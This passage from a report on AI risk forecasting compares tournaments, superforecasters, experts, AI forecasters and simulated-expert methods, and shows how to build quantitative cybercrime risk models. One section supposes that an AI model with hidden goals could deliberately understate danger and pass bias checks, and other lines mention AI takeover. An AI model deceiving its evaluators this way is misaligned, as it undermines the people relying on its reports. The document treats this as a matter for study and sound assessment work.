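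Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners would. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon prove them wrong. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave more ordinary explanations. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten the question. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

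The experts weren't a representative sample either. About 42% of the experts across all the risks had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement.

People with high reciprocal scores, meaning they were good at predicting other people's answers, gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth, the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 1.82% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, though only five experts were in this group. This would favour the low estimates if this skill carried over to predicting the distant future, but nobody has shown that it does. Superforecasters did better mainly at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group whose members have discussed forecasts together for years.

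### The 2025 accuracy check

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Those about AI included four on well-known tests: scores on the MATH benchmark of competition problems, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and on QuALITY (questions about long texts), and the date when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

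| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' probability gives a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' gives 0.84, both far worse than the score for a forecast of 50%.

Experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters, but this doesn't show that specialists forecast technology better in general. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Experts expected faster progress in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions,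 the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

The group medians were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, but neither beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The institute explains that the algorithm suited many of the questions, which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. That explanation is fair, but plenty of questions in a risk review are of the same kind.

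### Choosing whom to trust

The institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. Short-run accuracy therefore did not show whose long-run forecasts to believe, as the organisers had hoped it would. Weighting the participants by accuracy would give a reviewer little reason to move towards either the experts' 12% or the superforecasters' 2.13%.

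One likely reason is that the short-run questions had little to do with the disagreement. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If worried and unworried people expect much the same things to happen by 2025, what happens by then can't show which of them is right.

Records on short-run forecasts may be more useful for judging when advanced AI will arrive. The research group Epoch AI reports in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks. A record of accurate benchmark forecasts is therefore some evidence for a person's timeline, though it is little evidence of whether the resulting systems would be dangerous.

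For a quantity that will be known within a year or two, a reviewer should start with the trend, compare it with the median forecasts of AI experts and superforecasters, and ask anyone whose forecast differs from both to explain why. On AI capabilities, it makes sense to trust AI experts only slightly more than superforecasters, because the four questions about AI test results all depended on the same unexpectedly fast progress and so count as fewer than four independent tests. For the risk of catastrophe by 2100, neither group has a record that would justify ignoring the other.

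### The record up to late 2026

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since then. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October. Todd writes about AI and is a member of the panel, so some of the forecasts were his own. The table combines his comparison with forecasts that the panel published. FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming benchmark. The time horizon is the length of software task that the best model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs.

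| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by the end of 2030 (median expert, 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average forecast) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
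| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

The time-horizon figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The record was 1.5 hours when that survey opened on 20 April, and it doubled before the survey closed.

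According to Todd, the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what they predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months would have done fairly well. He adds that his own early forecasts were often halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster trend continued. This complicates the advice to start with a trend, because a forecaster has to decide which years to include.

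Todd chose which forecasts to include, and he mostly compared their central estimates with the outcomes instead of scoring whole distributions. But so many misses in the same direction are hard to dismiss. Reviewers should probably treat older forecasts of AI capabilities as too slow unless the forecaster has updated them. They can't apply the same correction to forecasts of harm, because AI improved much faster than people expected but had little effect on the economy as a whole (see the last row of the table).

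### The Riemann hypothesis and the limits of one event

The most striking surprise came in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind. The panel surveyed in 2025 expected faster progress. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially assist in solving one, by the end of 2030, and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less for 2040, and another quarter gave 81% or more.

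On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the proof and announced the next day that every step was valid. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to a problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

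The median expert gave an event a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and it happened in 2026. Suppose a reviewer is considering two theories about the panel. Either it is well calibrated, or it is too cautious about AI and the events it gives a 20% chance happen 50% of the time. The event was 2.5 times as likely under the second theory. A reviewer who was 90% sure that the panel was well calibrated should now be 78% sure, which is a noticeable change but far from a refutation.

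Even that overstates the evidence, because people are discussing this forecast only because the event happened. If a well-calibrated panel gives 20% to each of twenty independent events, there is a 99% chance that at least one will occur, and people will remember that one. If seven out of ten such events occurred, on questions the reviewer had chosen beforehand, that result would be about 150 times as likely under the second theory as under the first. This figure assumes that the ten are independent, but forecasts about benchmarks, revenue and mathematical proofs mostly aren't.

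The proof also shows how much depends on the wording. The institute will resolve the panel's question as a yes only if it has a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute and a majority of five specialists agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that people would probably not have made it without AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster described the words "substantially assisting" as "highly subjective language". The forecasting site Metaculus has a stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires the AI system to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. A computer-checked proof that a mathematician found together with Claude doesn't meet those conditions by itself. The 17 people who answered the Metaculus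 question gave a median date of December 2035, and a reviewer who compared that date with the panel's percentages would be comparing forecasts of two different events.

### Matching the forecast to the question

Before entering any forecast, reviewers should compare its definition and dates with those in their own question. These details are often in the small print. In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The threshold in California's law is worded similarly, but its damage figure is $1 billion, a hundred times lower.

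A mismatch between two questions can also suggest an effect that may not exist. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully substitute for human labour) arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%. Hadshar compares this with the 0.225% that the same people had given for extinction by 2100 and concludes that their estimate more than quadrupled. But the 0.225% was for extinction caused by AI, while the later question didn't mention a cause. In the tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of extinction from any cause at 1%. The respondents may well have had AI in mind when they answered the later question, but the rise could come partly or wholly from the change in wording.

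The usual definitions of catastrophe are both too broad and too narrow for loss of control. They include a pandemic that terrorists cause with help from an obedient AI model, but leave out a future in which AI systems take over without killing many people.

Forecasts also need a date, because forecasters revise them. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel's superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, about twice the experts' increase. They now expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030. A reviewer who relied on the 2022 tournament would assume that superforecasters expect slower progress than experts do, which is no longer true on this question.

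### Keeping groups separate and treating forecasts as judgments

Averaging the tournament's two figures for an AI catastrophe, 2.13% and 12%, gives about 7%, which represents neither group. Each group should have its own row in the review, with the number of people, how the organisers recruited them, and the spread of their answers. Superforecasters don't always give the lower number. For the 50-death event, their median in Wave 9 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public.

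The spread deserves its own column, because a table of medians leaves out both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that each accounted for about half of the total variation across the panel's early questions.

A forecast is still a judgment, however careful the procedure. If 300 experts give a median of 2%, the reviewer can calculate a narrow confidence interval around it, but the interval only shows how much the median might change with a different sample of experts. Doubling the panel would narrow the interval even if no one had learned more about AI. In a review, the 2% therefore belongs with the elicited judgments, separate from measured results such as a break-in rate from an uplift study, and should appear with the reasons for it and the forecasters' record on similar questions.

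### Preferring conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that some other event happens. In Wave 9, forecasters estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of people within five years, in two possible futures. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians:

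| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Such forecasts are more useful to a reviewer than a single overall figure because they separate two questions with very different records. People can check forecasts of AI progress within a few years, and those have mostly been too slow. Nobody can yet check the step from progress to catastrophe. If rapid progress starts to look more likely, a reviewer can change the weight on that column and keep the rest. Leaving aside the moderate scenario, a 25% chance of rapid progress gives a risk by 2100 of roughly

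0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

and a 75% chance gives 8%. The reviewer needs a real probability for these weights, so the panel's predicted vote shares won't do.

It would be a mistake, for several reasons, to mark the claim in the running example as supported by the cybercrime forecasts, even though the figures appear to match it. The claim is that losses in 2031 will be at least 50% higher than if attackers and defenders had only the AI of late 2026, and $70 billion is 52% more than $46 billion.

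The FBI's figures include only reported losses, and they cover individuals as well as organisations. Many of the panellists expected deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to drive the increase, and individuals would bear much of that loss. AI also keeps improving after 2026 in the slow scenario, so a comparison with a world in which it stopped could show a larger effect.

A third problem has the opposite effect. The forecasts for the two scenarios already differ by 24% in 2026 ($31 billion against $25 billion), before the period in the claim begins. From 2026 to 2031, losses grow by a factor of 2.26 with rapid progress and 1.84 with slow progress, a difference of 23%. Less than half of the 52% gap therefore comes from the years the claim covers.

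Conditional forecasts also aren't estimates of cause and effect. A world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways, such as how much money AI companies raise and how governments regulate them, and forecasters account for those differences too. A reviewer could enter the 23% as indirect evidence that the effect may fall short of the threshold, then ask a panel the exact question.

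### Finding the most informative questions

Reviewers can't commission forecasts on everything, so they need to know which questions would change the risk estimate most. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find these questions. A conditional tree is a simple diagram that shows how much each of several possible events would raise or lower the probability of a final outcome, in this case human extinction caused by AI by 2100.

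The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the risk of extinction, then looked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by, say, 2030 and would raise that estimate a lot. The interviewee chose the best one, gave a new estimate assuming it had happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates. The team turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the team used their answers, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the worried experts' views, to choose a shorter list. The same eight then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question.

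To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated the value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. Say that p is the current probability of the outcome and r is the probability after the forecaster learns the answer. The size of the change is

D = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

This is the gain in expected logarithmic score from using r instead of p, if r is right. The value of information is the average of D over the two possible answers:

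Value = P(yes) × D(yes) + P(no) × D(no)

A forecaster who is already almost certain can't learn much from any question. The researchers therefore divide the value by its maximum, which is what the forecaster would gain from learning the final outcome itself:

Maximum = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% probability and considers two questions: whether AI agents will carry out a major cyberattack on their own by 2030, and whether an AI system will seize control of a government by then.

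| | Cyberattack | Seizure of a government |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 20% | 1% |
| Catastrophe if yes | 30% | 90% |
| Catastrophe if no | 5% | 9.2% |
| Value of information | 0.044 | 0.018 |
| Share of the maximum | 14% | 6% |

The seizure would change the forecaster's mind far more, but it will almost certainly not happen, and the forecaster would learn little if it didn't. The cyberattack question is therefore worth about two and a half times as much. Interviewees often proposed dramatic, unlikely events instead.

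McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with the AI questions with the most users on two forecasting platforms. For questions resolving by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For those resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their best question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

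The ninefold advantage probably overstates how much the interviews contributed. The team had screened its own 75 questions for informativeness, but it picked the platform questions by popularity, and people may follow a question just because it is interesting. Eight people who put the risk of extinction below 1% gave all the scores in the comparison, and they had also helped with the screening. In a smaller survey, experts who were more worried about AI cared more about whether developers had managed to align advanced systems, while the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm. A reviewer would need both groups to score the questions. McCaslin and colleagues also define a "value of discrimination", which measures how much an answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. This may be the more useful number for loss of control.

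The full process takes a lot of work, so the researchers suggest shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions. A small review could ask each panellist which event by 2030 would most change their estimate, how likely it is, and what they would believe afterwards. The scores depend on people predicting their own reactions correctly, and nobody can test that until the first questions resolve in 2030. Few participants changed their minds in the 2022 tournament, so some people may react less than they expect.

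## Using AI models as forecasters and stand-in experts

Human forecasting panels take weeks and expert elicitations can take months, so researchers have started using AI for both. An AI forecaster estimates the chance of an event, such as an interest rate cut in March, and people can score the forecast soon afterwards. A stand-in expert is a language model (an AI system trained mainly on text) that answers an elicitation's questions in an assigned role, such as a malware analyst. It estimates quantities that nobody may ever observe, such as the chance that a gang using a certain AI model gets past a company's defences. AI forecasters now have a good record on short-term questions, but the evidence for stand-in experts is thinner and less direct.

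### Accuracy on short-term questions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. Half of the questions are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The rest are "market questions" from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and many of these are about one-off events. Epoch AI points out that AI models can't have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows them yet.

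AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from the company Cassi AI was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. Overall, Cassi and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, with a difference well within chance (p = 0.41).

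Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone, although they usually do better in teams. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But the institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

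Another complication is that forecasters who answer a market question see the site's price from ten days before the deadline. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what someone would score by submitting that price unchanged. Higher scores are better:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| The institute's basic AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
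| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price they had seen. Most AI systems therefore got much of their score from the human traders who set that price. Cassi and the superforecasters seem to have added some information beyond the market price, though only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved.

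Metaculus runs a stricter test, in which ten professional forecasters compete with AI "bots" that can't see the professionals' answers. If an event happens, the score for that question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots averaged a score of −20, meaning it typically gave the true outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the average was −0.26, a gap of about 0.3%. That gap was far from statistically significant, although four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. The questions in this series resolve within months. Examples in *FutureEval Spring Results* include how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public.

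AI has done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that an AI system from the company Preseen came third in the spring cup. On 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, cautions that these tournaments aren't strict head-to-head tests. Even so, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months.

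### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of AI models' forecasts of catastrophic risk. It began with four models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The institute chose the eligible models that scored highest on an index of AI capabilities, taking at most one from each family.

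Each week, every model in the system chooses its own web searches, reads the sources it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and a list of key sources, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The dashboard shows each model's forecasts and their median. Here are the medians from 10 September next to those of the institute's human expert panel, which answered similar questions in May and June. "Catastrophe" means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

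| Catastrophe | AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The disagreement is almost entirely about AI. Subtracting the AI figure from the total for 2050 leaves 2.5 percentage points for the models and 2.2 for the experts. (Medians don't subtract exactly, so this is only a rough check.)

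The median estimate from four AI models for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6%. Opus 5 gave 1.5%, a quarter of the median, and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%, so the other two estimates must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%.

The models also estimate how the risk depends on AI progress. When they assumed that AI capabilities in March 2027 would reach a level each had given only a 25% chance of exceeding, their forecasts of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise a probability of 0.47% to about 0.67%.

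For loss of control, the most relevant AIRO question is the chance that AI leaves humanity disempowered, because it doesn't depend on a death toll. The dashboard's cyber forecasts are harder to use for the running example because they don't measure direct losses. An incident can reach a severity level through deaths or through an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage. For example, one level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in economic damage.

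### How Scalable Delphi works

*Scalable Delphi*, which first appeared in February 2026, describes a way to run a whole Delphi study with language models:

1. The analyst writes down the quantity, the assumptions and the evidence.
2. The analyst sets up five roles for a language model. In the cybersecurity version they are a specialist in defending networks, a malware engineer, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
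3. In each role, the model separately gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons.
4. A language model acting as mediator summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without showing which role they came from.
5. The model revises its estimate in each role after receiving the summary, and the analyst takes the mean or median.

The researchers first tested the stand-ins on quantities with known answers. On three cybersecurity benchmarks, they hid one AI system's success rate and asked the models to estimate it from the other results. The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the other systems' average gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The models' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

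When the researchers removed the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks, the correlation fell below zero on two of the three benchmarks. The accuracy therefore depended heavily on the models' prior knowledge of the named systems. Simple recall of the results probably doesn't explain the accuracy, because two of the benchmarks came out after both models' training data ended.

These tests used only one round, so they didn't measure whether the mediator and revisions help. Predicting one benchmark score from a list of similar scores is also much easier than predicting what criminals will do.

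The researchers then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated the chance that criminals with a given AI model could develop malware, and their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of the first panel, and therefore at least 11.6 points from the second. In a study of melting ice sheets, both language models estimated that sea level would rise about 65 millimetres by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human median of 120.

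Analysts could use AI stand-ins to find ambiguous questions before they take up experts' time. In a ransomware study, for example, the briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. The question was about the amount per payment, but most of the stand-ins multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The researchers found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning. When they reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median. In this case, though, the researchers had human answers to show them that something was wrong.

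### Simulated experts in the cybercrime study

The research organisation SaferAI used simulated experts in its cybercrime project because its nine risk models required thousands of estimates. Nine human experts also estimated the factors in the model of ransomware attacks against small companies, so the two groups can be compared directly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes how the team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five expert roles. The prompts asked it to consider the difficulty of a benchmark task, make a first estimate and consider the implications of its range before giving a final answer. The team used a single round of estimates because a second had made little difference in early trials.

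The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that a step in an attack succeeds, were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These quantities are multiplied together, so if three of them are each 50% below the human figures, the total is an eighth as large. In some cases the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times that of the simulated experts.

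The comparison can't show who was right, since nobody knows the true values and nine people are a small sample. But the simulated experts were sometimes inconsistent, estimating that a more capable AI model would help criminals less.

The human experts also gave more weight to extreme losses as AI became more capable, while the simulated experts showed no clear pattern. This difference matters to regulators, who may care most about extreme losses. The other eight risk models used simulated experts to estimate the effect of AI, with one human expert checking for implausible values. The researchers warn that their estimates of total risk may be too low.

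### Conditional and long-range questions

Skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to the questions in a risk review. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasting.

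The cyberattack claim requires an estimate of what AI progress will cause, which is even harder to make. The institute is studying causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. This gives them true answers they couldn't get in the real world, though the game is much simpler.

AI forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI, as people do. Alexander reports that AI solved a Millennium Problem in 2026, although that summer the top human and AI forecasters had given only a 5% chance of this happening by the end of the year.

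Human forecasters have no record for 2100 either, but that doesn't make the AI figures more reliable. In the institute's 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to their long-run estimates of risk. A good score on ForecastBench is therefore little reason to prefer the models' estimate of 6% for 2050 to the experts' 2%.

Reviewers can at least give the AI models and the human panel the same calibration questions, including some conditional ones. The answers should be unknown when the questions are asked. *AI forecasting in 2026* criticises claims that rest on backtests, in which researchers ask an AI about past events and try to hide the outcomes from it. Researchers in one such study found leaks in 1.65% of the search results.

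### Shared errors and borrowed estimates

Agreement among several language models is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters, because the models have learned from much of the same text. If the errors of AIRO's four models had a correlation of 0.8, the four together would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters. Nobody knows the actual correlation for catastrophes, but all four models come from two companies.

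Bots built by different people can also share errors. In Metaculus's spring survey, nine of the ten highest-placed bot makers who responded had used GPT-5.4 in their final forecasts. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12 against the professionals, far worse than a team of the best ten. Weak bots must explain part of the gap, but combining more bots didn't cancel out their errors.

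Human experts have also read many of the same sources, so they differ from models only in degree. Still, changing the role in a prompt is a poor substitute for finding someone with different experience. In the *Scalable Delphi* version of the ransomware study, first-round estimates from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, and feedback reduced this to 0.5. Estimates from the same role on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after feedback. Reviewers should therefore use models from several developers, vary the wording as well as the roles, and report how much the estimates differed before any feedback.

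Models can also repeat what people have published. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. AIRO's three figures for an AI catastrophe are close to the 0.35%, 5% and 12% that AI experts gave for the same dates in the 2022 tournament. This may be a coincidence, but the tournament results are public and the models search the web.

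Good human forecasters also look up earlier estimates, which can improve accuracy. This is a problem only when a reviewer counts the resulting forecast as new evidence. Reviewers can check whether a model's listed sources include earlier surveys and rerun the question with those pages blocked. Since the model's training text may contain the same surveys, reviewers should also give it a made-up survey with a much higher figure. If the forecast moves most of the way towards that figure, the original forecast probably depended on published numbers too, and reviewers should record it under the same entry as those numbers.

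### When AI helps to judge AI

AIRO asks models from OpenAI and Anthropic how dangerous AI will become, and both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Training could make a model understate the danger without anyone intending it. A model with hidden goals might also understate it deliberately, and its estimate would then be least reliable when the danger was greatest. A low estimate from an AI model is therefore only weak evidence that the danger is low.

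The results so far don't show a consistent bias. AIRO's models gave higher risk estimates than the human experts did, mostly for risks from AI, whereas models that play down AI's dangers would be expected to give lower ones. In the cybercrime study, however, Claude's estimates of how much AI helps criminals were often lower than the humans'. For the most skilled attackers, one of its reasons was that current AI tools would hinder them. That may be correct, and the more cautious human experts gave similar estimates, but a reviewer should check this kind of answer.

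Reviewers can swap the developer named in a question and see whether the estimate changes. They can also ask for the probability that no catastrophe occurs and check that it and the original estimate add up to 100%. A third check is to compare the model's estimates with human ones on both AI and other dangers, as in the subtraction above. These checks would catch unintentional bias, but a capable model with a reason to mislead could pass all of them, so the case for low risk must not depend on the AI estimates.

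For this reason, and because the estimates aren't independent, reviewers should report human and AI figures separately and never average them. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does this for political forecasts, showing expert, community and AI probabilities along with the AI systems' reasons.

Besides the details that any forecast needs, an AI entry should give the exact model versions, the prompt and whether the models could search the web. AIRO's line-up is meant to follow the capability index, so its median can change just because a new model has joined. When the line-up changes, analysts should run the old and new models side by side for at least one week and report both medians.

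## Combining the evidence in a quantitative risk model

A reviewer of the cyberattack claim may by now have incident records, uplift studies, forecasts and probabilities elicited from experts, but no estimate of losses. A risk model combines this evidence by assigning a probability or quantity to each step from a hazard to a harm.

In the simplest kind, analysts just multiply. Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 200 times a year. Each attempt has three steps, with probabilities of success of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and it fails unless all three succeed. A successful attack costs the victim $5 million. The expected yearly loss is

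200 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × $5 million = $60 million

With help from AI, the criminals make 300 attempts, and the probabilities rise to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4:

300 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $5 million = $180 million

Losses triple, although none of the inputs rises by more than 50%. The number of attempts grows by a factor of 1.5, and the overall chance of success doubles from 6% to 12%. Analysts can use logarithms to divide the increase between the two, as *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* does. The extra attempts account for ln 1.5 / ln 3, or 37%, of the increase, and the better chance of success accounts for the other 63%.

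The arithmetic is easy. It is much harder to find a defensible number for each input and to know whether multiplying them is right.

### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025, SaferAI published one of the most detailed methods so far. Murray and colleagues set out six steps, which the team then applied to cybercrime:

1. Choose scenarios. The team combined types of attacker, target and method, which gave hundreds of possibilities, and kept nine. They include phishing (tricking people with fake messages), ransomware attacks on small and large companies, disruption of infrastructure, and espionage by states.
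2. Break each scenario into factors, covering attackers, attempts, the steps of an attack and damage. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 categories.
3. Set a baseline without AI, using records of past attacks. A specialist reviews each baseline.
4. Pick measurable indicators of what AI can do. From two dozen hacking benchmarks, the team chose Cybench, which has 40 exercises in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.
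5. Have experts estimate each factor for AI models that can do benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the fifth step, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated AI's effect in one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to give 50 estimates per round, for ten factors at five levels of difficulty. Simulated experts estimated AI's effect in the other eight models.

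The baseline isn't entirely free of AI. The team assumed that any AI available to attackers in the baseline couldn't do even the easiest benchmark task in the model. But many of the baseline statistics cover the previous two or three years, and GPT-4o could solve 12.5% of Cybench by May 2024. If some of those attackers had useful help from AI, the baseline is too high and the estimated uplift is too low. The benchmarks also don't measure skill at deceiving people, which is central to phishing.

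The cyberattack claim is about progress after 2026, so a reviewer needs a different comparison. In principle, the method lets the reviewer set the indicators to the level of the best AI at the end of 2026 instead of using the baseline without AI. But the scale ends with a model that can do every task. If the best models of 2026 are already close to that point, the benchmarks can't measure most of the progress made by 2031, and the analysts will need harder tasks and another panel.

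### Running the simulation

Murray and colleagues turn each expert's range into a probability distribution. They use the Beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1, for probabilities, and a related curve with adjustable limits for quantities such as the number of attackers. The computer draws one value for each factor, calculates the total loss, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimated loss is.

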